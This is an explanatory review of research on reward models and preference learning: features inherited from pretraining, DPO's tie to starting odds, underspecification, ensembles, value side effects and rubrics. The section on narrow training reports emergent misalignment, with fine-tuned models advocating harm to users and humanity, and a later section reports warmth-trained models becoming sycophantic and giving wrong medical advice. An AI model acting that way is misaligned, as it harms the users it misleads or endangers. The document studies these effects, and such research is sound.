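The most direct evidence that comparisons select existing features comes from experiments that leave the language model unchanged. Liu, Li and colleagues (*SparseRM*, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. They counted how often each direction was active in preferred and in rejected answers, and kept the 128 directions most typical of each. They then trained a small scoring network on the resulting 256 numbers, using 1,000 labelled pairs per task.

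With the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, this scoring network was more accurate on truthfulness than reward models whose training also adjusted the language model, and it beat most of them on two safety datasets. It had under 1% as many trainable weights. Its training could not change the language model, so the features it used to recognise safety were already in it. The comparison somewhat favours the small network, because every competitor was also limited to 1,000 pairs, and the larger networks might have outperformed it with more. The underlying language models had also been instruction-tuned, so some of these features may come from earlier human feedback rather than from pretraining.

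Other researchers have looked for such features in reward models themselves. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) traces scores to a small number of interpretable features, and *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in a trained reward model. But these features may have formed during training on preference comparisons rather than during pretraining.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs at most 130 examples and doesn't change the model's weights. It records the average activity of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, while the model judges the examples correctly. It then inserts that activity into selected heads when the model judges a new answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, from 75.9% to 78.0% on RewardBench's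 safety questions and from 70.6% to 78.9% on reasoning. The examples added little on safety because the model already judged it fairly well when simply asked which response was better.

Another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, correctly answered 4.9% of safety questions involving images when asked directly, and 81.6% with the method. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model could tell the answers apart but nearly always picked the wrong one. A few examples can correct a reversed preference far more easily than they could teach a new distinction.

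A reward model trained on comparisons about one subject can also judge answers about others. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone, it scored 83.3 on RewardBench, against 84.4 for one trained on votes from the whole site. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, the scores were 75.0 and 76.7. Votes on mathematics can't have taught the model much about harm, so most of its ability to judge harm probably came from the base model. Some of the transfer may only reflect a preference for general qualities such as clarity. Errors on harmlessness also later grew as the researchers trained a larger network on more of the site's votes.

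### Do stronger base models need fewer comparisons?

If pretraining supplies the concepts, a better base model should learn more from the same comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, which they pretrained from scratch. An appendix to *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) compares a very small model, Pythia-70M, with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

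| Comparisons | Base models | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | T5, 220 million to 3 billion parameters | 65.8% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | T5, same sizes | 66.7% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| rm-static | Pythia 70 million, Llama 1 and 3 billion | 60.5% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| SHP | same models | 60.8% | 64.4% | 66.5% |

Accuracy rose with model size in every row. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the summarisation data added about 1.1 points, so moving from the smallest T5 to the largest improved accuracy roughly as much as five doublings, or about thirty times the data, would. This conversion is rough because the two projects used different networks and the gain from a doubling varies.

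In the same appendix, a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero raised accuracy by about one point in nearly every case, which also hints that few features matter.

None of the four datasets isolates harm, fairness or respect, and larger models are better at understanding text generally. The nearest evidence on a value concept comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that larger reward models gained less from each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF, perhaps because they had less left to learn. A proper test would set a standard, such as correctly judging a set of diagnostic cases about consent, and count how many comparisons weak and strong base models need to reach it. These experiments instead fix the number of comparisons and measure average accuracy.

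### Love and freedom

The clearest evidence of what reward models inherit from pretraining comes from how they score one-word answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a language model's text. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma about 256,000. Two of the reward models came from the same developer, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom".

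Both of these reward models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect this bias comes from the preference data rather than pretraining, because such words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference systematically. They again studied ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They varied the wording of the question to make 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. This time they scored words from dictionaries compiled by psychologists, including 263 words related to agency or communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern pursuing one's own goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships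 with others.

For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group only about 61% of the time. In a search of the full vocabularies, the Llama-based models' ten best answers still included more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 against 2.33. The Gemma-based models' ten best included five communion words and no agency words.

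A second dictionary covered five moral concerns. As answers to the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. For the question about the worst thing, only the difference on care reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, and the difference on fairness was no longer statistically clear. A model that ranks authority words relatively high for both questions may just score those words highly whatever the question, so these results are weaker evidence about values.

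Public reward models also differ in size, training data and method. To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves assign to the words. The same split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. One can therefore work backwards from two models to the reward that would turn the first into the second, which is proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities they give an answer. Very rare tokens can make this difference huge, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

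½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama 30%, for example, the result would be 0.22. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would score less than 0.00001, despite its much larger log ratio. By this measure, "Freedom" most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model, and "Love" ranked next to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The gap generally widened as the models grew, so a stronger base model may reduce the number of comparisons needed without weakening the reward model's preference for certain values.

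### How many comparisons it takes to shift a leaning

To find out whether training on comparisons removes the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. They used subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from one dataset, and a second dataset of 77,000. For the second dataset, they took a snapshot every 1,000 updates, with sixteen comparisons per update. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four snapshots (about 64,000 comparisons) and then levelled off, before the models had seen the whole dataset once. A second pass did not close it.

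Larger datasets reduced the final gap, and about 100,000 comparisons appeared necessary to close most of it. But a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap from the others did not close at the largest dataset size, and on the 77,000 comparisons it seemed to widen. A public pair of reward models based on Llama and Gemma also remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

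The figure of 100,000 depends heavily on the kind of comparison. These were general preference datasets, and presumably few of their pairs weighed love against freedom. If the theory of diagnostic cases is right, a few hundred comparisons aimed at the difference might have had more effect, but the researchers didn't try this. They tracked the training using only one prompt, two dimensions of value and small models. One-word answers also leave out situations in which values conflict, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. It would matter more for harm if Llama and Gemma led to different verdicts on a painful tattoo or a near miss, but nobody has yet shown this.

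Whether balanced data can remove a leaning also depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied language models rather than reward models. Using 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, they produced eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version on new mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers. When the versions were trained to imitate example answers, a roughly even mixture brought all of them back to balance. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a reward model, an even mixture left each version close to where it had started. Versions with a stronger initial leaning needed a larger majority of opposing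 examples to restore balance.

The mathematics of DPO explains this. DPO compares the new model's odds between two answers with the starting model's odds. If a share s of the comparisons favours answer A over answer B, the loss is smallest when

new odds = starting odds × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β),

where β sets the strength of the tie to the starting model. An even split makes the factor equal to one, so the starting odds survive however many comparisons there are. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a model that favours A by 99 to 1 needs about 61% of the comparisons to favour B before it is neutral. The same formula turns a 60% majority into odds of 58 to 1 for a model that starts neutral, which fits the researchers' finding that training amplified imbalances in the data.

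An ordinary reward model has no such tie. Its loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals s, whatever the initial scores were. If annotators split evenly on a pair and have judged it often enough, training should therefore remove any initial leaning on that pair. Inherited leanings should persist mainly on cases that the comparisons don't cover, or when training stops early.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

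Standard tests often don't reveal what a reward model has inherited from pretraining, which makes the inheritance harder to manage. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields in which changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, could change how a model behaved on specially designed tests.

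Underspecification differs from the problem of the robot that learned to spin its joints, where the data favoured a shortcut. Every model trained on such data should learn that shortcut. With underspecification, identically trained models go wrong in different ways, so a developer can detect the problem by training several and comparing them.

Eisenstein and colleagues did this for reward models. They pretrained each size of T5 five times with different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same within each group, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of sixteen answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Random picks would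 differ 94% of the time, so the models had a lot in common. Still, the answers one reward model picked scored clearly lower under models with a different pretraining seed than under models with the same one. This gap persisted in the larger models, and reinforcement learning widened the disagreement.

The split-half check by Bai and colleagues was even more lenient than it seemed, because both of their reward models had base models pretrained on the same text. Any bias from pretraining could therefore affect both.

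Later work found that scores vary even when pretraining is the same. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on one dataset of about 50,000 pairs. On RewardBench answers, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, which is a standard deviation of about two points. A lead of one point already implies a 73% preference. The gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the layers differed by more than a constant. All ten shared one frozen Gemma model, so the experiment can't measure how much pretraining contributes. They also trained for only half a pass through the data, so part of the variation may be left over from their random starting weights.

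### Combining reward models

An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the mean or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant, which would make a median or minimum across models meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

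In best-of-N sampling on summaries with the largest T5, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90%. Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement among their ten layers to make reinforcement learning more cautious where the scores were uncertain. In a test with GPT-2, a small, old language model, this cut the share of training runs that ended worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, with about the same average reward.

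An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the labels didn't favour lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models pretrained from five different seeds, about half the language model's answers were lists. Similarly, summaries doubled in length, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement gives false confidence.

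Reward models from different families may be more useful for finding cases to label than for averaging their scores. A developer could train reward models based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen on the same comparisons, then pay annotators to judge the cases on which they disagree most. The three were pretrained separately, so they are more likely to disagree about the tattoo than several scoring layers on one network are. But the families probably learned from much of the same public text, and if harm mostly means injury in that text, all three could agree on a reading that the annotators would reject.

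## How far trained values carry to new kinds of cases

If several reward models learn the same wrong version of a value, the error may do little damage while developers score only cases like those in the training data. On other cases, three things can go wrong. A reward model may rank unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Training on one value, such as respect for a user's choices, may weaken another, such as attention to the user's distress. Training on a narrow task may also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training did not cover. Researchers have tested reward models for ranking errors, but the main experiments on the other two problems used language models, which write answers instead of scoring them.

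### Reward models on unfamiliar cases

A reward model can misjudge a new case because it learned the wrong thing or because it learned nothing relevant. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn to pack paintbrushes when the person meant art supplies. Or it may judge paintbrushes correctly but give modelling clay an arbitrary score, because nothing like clay appeared in training. *GIFT* handles new objects without retraining by asking a language model what the person was trying to do and then treating the clay as if it were the paintbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or wording.

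Evidence that reward models for text lose accuracy under distribution shift goes back to 2023, when Clymer and colleagues released the GENIES benchmark. Also in 2023, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues took a small reward model trained on English and translated its test pairs into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts, and to 65.7% when they translated only the responses. They also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses. A few such changes lowered the model's accuracy faster than its confidence, while many changes lowered both, so the model was most overconfident on cases that were only slightly unfamiliar.

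A reward model can transfer poorly even to a new dataset about the same value. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with labels from a weaker model. One standard method tied for the best result on Anthropic's data but transferred poorly to RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

High scores on newer safety tests indicate that reward models recognise clear cases of harm, but are little evidence of how they handle tattoos or near misses. Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models on RewardBench 2, with safety scores from 88.1% to 96.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The same models score between 35.0% and 66.3% on following precise instructions. The safety prompts, unlike most of the benchmark, come from an existing dataset, and the researchers were deliberately cautious about cases where users might disagree over what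 a model should do.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested moral judgement and fairness more directly in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They turned existing tests of language models into pairs of texts and recorded which text each of 27 reward models scored higher. The table gives accuracy for five leading reward models. The safety test pairs a safe response with an unsafe one. The moral norms test pairs two courses of action, one of which breaks a social norm that the prompt does not state. The ethics test covers justice, duty, virtue, everyday morality and which of two situations is more pleasant.

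| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

The model that leads on RewardBench leads on none of the other tests. Within the safety test, discrimination was the weakest category for four of the five models, which scored 76% to 86% on it and at least 90% on dangerous information.

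On everyday morality, INF-ORM-70B preferred the acceptable action in only 39% of properly matched pairs, which is worse than guessing. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez put an explicit instruction in the prompt, the figure rose to 99.6%. The model could evidently tell the actions apart, but its scores did not reflect the difference until the prompt made it relevant. A reward model can therefore have a concept and still score poorly on an unfamiliar test because of how researchers pose the question.

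An explicit instruction had less effect on how the models handled stereotypes. In this test, a reward model chooses between a stereotypical continuation of a sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype. Skywork-8B chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but the rate was 64% for pairs about gender, 58% for occupations, 43% for race and 40% for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 preferred gender stereotypes by a statistically clear margin and none preferred the opposite. A developer who checked only the overall figure, or only the pairs about race, would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to avoid stereotypes in general.

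Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but this link disappeared when the researchers compared only models from the same base family. The base model predicted stereotype avoidance better than the RewardBench ranking did, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit tendencies from pretraining.

A model can also avoid stereotypes so strongly that it chooses irrelevant text. Given a coherent stereotypical sentence and an irrelevant one, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant one 56% of the time, but only about 13% of the time when explicitly instructed to continue the text. The other four models nearly always chose the coherent sentence, which is the right choice if relevance matters.

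### From scoring answers to writing them

Eleven of the 27 models were language models trained with DPO, which score an answer by how much training changed its probability. On gender stereotypes, these models clustered near neutral, while most of the dedicated reward models did not, so findings about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

The training method partly explains how far values carry to new kinds of cases. DPO discourages a language model from moving far from the probabilities it started with, while ordinary reward-model training has no such constraint. Training a language model to imitate good answers includes no rejected ones, so it provides no direct information about where a value stops applying. Judging also differs from acting, because a language model may recognise advice as dangerous and still give it.

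Errors in a reward model do not carry over directly to the language model trained on it. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compares the accuracy that reward models lost on altered inputs with the performance of the resulting language models under similar alterations. The correlation was −0.26, which could easily be chance, since the reported p-value implies only about ten models. A measure of how the reward models' confidence changed across all the test cases predicted performance much better. A reward model can lose little accuracy while the gaps between its scores generally narrow, and the optimiser depends on those gaps.

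Experiments on language models are indirect evidence about reward models. They are more informative when they test how a base model organises values, because reward models start from the same base models.

### What training on one value does to the others

To measure side effects systematically, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained language models on one value at a time and tested them on many others. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. From a list of 211 behaviours, they kept 66 that a single reply can show and whose opposite a model would be willing to write. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, admitting uncertainty and avoiding padding. The filter removed values about catastrophic harm, because models refuse to write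 the counterexamples, so the results concern everyday conduct.

The comparisons came from six public datasets, including HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Community Alignment. A language model read 334,610 comparisons, most of them relevant to at least one value, and judged which response followed each value better. The labels therefore reflect that model's understanding of each value, not the original annotators' choices. Each value needed 4,000 comparisons, and each comparison could be used for only one value. Liu and colleagues found enough for 49 of the 66 values and dropped the other 17, though a lower requirement would have kept some of them.

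The researchers used four base models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They first taught each to follow instructions, using about 20,000 examples that involved none of the 66 values. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value. In a parallel experiment, they trained copies to imitate 5,000 synthetic answers per value.

The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain yes or no on pruning roses before a frost, so a confident answer competes with caution. A language model judged how well each reply followed the value in question. If *a* is the base model's average score on a value and *a′* the score after training on some other value, the transfer is

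(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

Suppose Liu and colleagues train a model to respect users' choices and then test how well it responds to signs of distress. If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the transfer is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the score instead falls to 0.45, the transfer is −0.15 / 0.60, or −0.25, because the model lost a quarter of its original score. A transfer of −1 would mean that the model never followed the tested value after training.

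On average, training raised the intended value by 0.26 to 0.42 on this scale, depending on the model and method. In the DPO experiment with Qwen-3-8B, it raised the intended value by an average of 0.33 and shifted other values by an average of 0.18 in either direction, more than half as much. The worst side effect lowered a value by 0.79.

The design of the test contributes to these effects, because every scenario forces a choice between two values and a gain for one tends to be a loss for another. But any given pair of values appears together in only five or six scenarios on average, while each value appears in about 340, so direct competition with the trained value can't explain most of the change.

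Developers would like to predict, before training, how training on one value will affect others, but the similarity of the values' descriptions is almost useless for this. Liu and colleagues used a standard text-comparison model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The rank correlation between this similarity and actual transfer was 0.05. Comparing example answers instead of descriptions worked considerably better.

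The best predictions of transfer used the base model's activations. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations on answers that followed the value and on answers that opposed it, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction called a persona vector, and the angle between two of these vectors measures how similarly the model represents the two values. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45 with actual transfer. Similarity is the same in both directions, but transfer is not. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. This asymmetry alone limits the correlation to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a developer would still need to test for side effects after training.

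The names of values don't indicate which ones can share a preference dataset, so using one dataset for several similar-sounding values may not reduce the number of comparisons needed. A persona vector could help identify values that might share data.

Side effects followed nearly the same pattern in different base models. Transfer scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between any two of the four DPO experiments, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between DPO and imitation. The training method or its data therefore mattered more than the base model, but method and data changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reward models use a third method, so the pattern may only partly hold for them.

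Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, with 2,000 comparisons per value. They then inserted a reply that violated the set into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked the model for more. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the values in the set had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions made no clear difference. One possible explanation for the correlation is that six closely related values act like one broad value with six times the data.

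### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, users asked for the same insecure code for a security class, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear, so the stated reason for the code evidently affected what the model learned.

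How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions it is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers found a misbehavior rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected for interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. The effect came late in training. After about 1,000 of the 5,400 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no measurable misalignment. Further examples taught it little more about the task but made its behaviour elsewhere much worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had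 learned.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 training datasets, using 3,202 test items about eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. Their score resembles the transfer score for rising values, with 0 for no change and 1 for the worst possible result. Scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect lost ability. Qwen's score may be near zero because the training method adjusted a smaller part of its unusual architecture. When they trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, scores stayed close to zero.

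These two studies appear to disagree, since Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility. The choice of training data probably explains much of the difference. In the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, which fits the weak results for smaller models in the other study. Datasets of sycophantic and made-up answers had much larger effects. Insecure code still raised the discrimination score by 0.18, an effect the original questions did not detect. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, the largest difference on any one kind of misbehaviour was typically 0.28.

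Some of the evidence is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for response length.

The effects of narrow training probably spread to other cases because broad changes are easier to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises research in which different narrow datasets moved a model in nearly the same internal direction, and a later argument that optimisers find the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. The direction seems to exist before the narrow training, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to features the model already had. In *What Shapes Emergent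 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on each test question before narrow training to partly predict how it would answer that question afterwards.

Training a model to have a desirable trait can also affect its other behavior. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models then made more factual errors, gave more incorrect medical advice and promoted conspiracy theories more often. According to the researchers' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the training data consisted of 3,667 exchanges in which they had made the answers warmer while trying to keep the content the same.

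In the published abstract by Ibrahim and colleagues, error rates are 10 to 30 percentage points higher for models trained to sound warmer, but the averages in the preprint are smaller. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and by 5.2 points on the 125 disinformation questions behind the finding about conspiracy theories. The average difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to nearly 12 when they said they were sad. Two models trained on the same conversations to sound colder did about as well as before or better, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the additional training.

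### A wrong concept, or a right one outweighed

A model that misbehaves after training may have the wrong idea of honesty or harm, or it may still have the right idea but give something else more weight. The second explanation fits the models trained to be warm better. They kept nearly all their general knowledge and refused openly harmful requests as often as before. Instructing the original models to be warm, without retraining them, produced a weaker version of the same errors, and an instruction can't erase what a model has learned about honesty. The errors also depended on what the user believed and felt, which suggests that the models put pleasing the user ahead of correct answers they could often still give.

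An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives similar evidence for emergent misalignment. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added the original model's direction for honesty to the misaligned model's activations. The honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, so the misaligned model could still use the original direction. But steering did not restore the original behavior, since the honesty score rose well above its original level and more than a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

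A model can have an intact idea of harm and still draw the wrong lesson from its training data. Examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". These are rival meanings, like the three readings of "harm". Setting the examples in a security class made the harmful reading less plausible. On this view, the model inferred too broad a rule from the examples, and following that rule outweighed its existing concern for the user.

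Liu and colleagues' transfer scores can't show which explanation is right, because their scenarios measure which of two values a model puts first. A model that scores lower on admitting uncertainty may understand uncertainty as well as before but give it lower priority.

The evidence for reward models is mixed. The jump from 39% to 99.6% on everyday morality indicates that the concept was present but had little influence on the score. The preference for gender stereotypes persisted despite an explicit instruction, so it looks more like a gap in what the reward models learned about fairness, perhaps because confounded features in the comparisons hid it. None of these experiments trained a reward model on narrow, misleading comparisons and then tested it on a wide range of values. The closest evidence is the reward model trained on StackExchange votes, which made more errors on harmlessness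 as its training data grew.

An optimiser will exploit a reward model's bad scores whatever their cause, but the right fix depends on the cause. A developer can test whether the scores depend on consent by using pairs of answers that differ only in whether an injured person consented. If they don't, the developer needs more diagnostic cases about consent. If the scores are wrong only when the answer that respects consent is also blunter or less helpful, the developer needs comparisons that set consent against politeness and helpfulness, and then needs to retest the other values.

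## Adding written definitions and reasons to the comparisons

A developer who already knows that consent matters can put it in a written definition. The sentence "harm is injury to someone who has not agreed to it" rules out two of the three readings of "harm" before anyone judges an example involving a tattoo. If the model understands the words, one sentence can settle several questions at once, whereas a comparison yields at most one bit.

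### What a definition is worth

In the earlier example, the meaning of "harm" depended on twenty yes-or-no questions, which allow about a million meanings. A definition that answers all twenty replaces at least 20 comparisons. If a shorter definition answers sixteen, it leaves 2^4 = 16 meanings, and four ideal comparisons can identify the right one. With random cases, the formula for 5% error and 95% confidence gives (ln 16 + ln 20) / 0.05, or about 115 comparisons, against 337 without the definition. The shorter definition removes nearly all the possible meanings but only about two thirds of the random comparisons, because ruling out even one meaning that is wrong in 5% of cases takes 59 comparisons at 95% confidence.

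A written definition can also rule out the correct meaning. Several published annotation guidelines define harm in terms of risk and leave out consent. A learner that treats such a definition as final cannot learn that harm depends on consent, however many judgements about tattoos it sees. If it instead treats the definition as strong evidence, enough judgements can outweigh it, just as they can outweigh a bias from pretraining.

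### Principles and rubrics

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model does most of the judging of harm in place of people. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. A copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. The two models repeat this a fixed number of times, with a new principle each time. Developers then train a new model on the revised answers and some ordinary helpful ones. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a random principle. These picks replace human comparisons in reinforcement learning.

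For the request about robbing a bank, a principle against encouraging illegal behaviour is enough to make the judge model choose the refusal. The method doesn't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons, but people write a few dozen sentences instead of judging many thousands of pairs. The reward model still receives one bit per pair, which depends on how the judge model applied the principle.

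The people who write a constitution may disagree as much as annotators do. In a later Anthropic project, about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. One statement was that AI should accept all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers had to filter out such conflicts before they could use the list.

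A rubric is narrower than a constitution because it lists the criteria for judging answers to one request. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. To make the training data, they gave a large "teacher" model pairs of answers with known preferences. The teacher compared the answers on relevant qualities, quoting the passages that supported each point, and condensed the differences into a few criteria. It then judged the pair again using only those criteria, and the researchers kept the rubric if the verdict matched the original preference.

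The method needed little data. The system averaged 85.6 on three benchmarks when the rubric writer had 1,000 training examples and 86.0 when it had 12,000. The judge improved with up to about 3,000 examples and then levelled off, in tests that went up to 20,000. The average was 79.0 with rubrics written without the detailed comparison of answers, and 76.4 with no rubric.

The result on harm is weaker than the average. The table compares CDRRM with two reward models that don't use rubrics. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore superficial features such as length.

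| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | RMB, helpfulness | RMB, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 44.8 | 79.8 | 76.7 |
| BR-RM-8B, which writes out its reasoning | 76.1 | 76.9 | 82.2 |
| CDRRM-8B, judge without extra training | 81.1 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| CDRRM-8B, judge trained on 3,000 examples | 81.0 | 88.1 | 78.4 |

Rubrics helped most where the problem was style or helpfulness. On harmlessness, CDRRM did worse than a model of the same size without rubrics.

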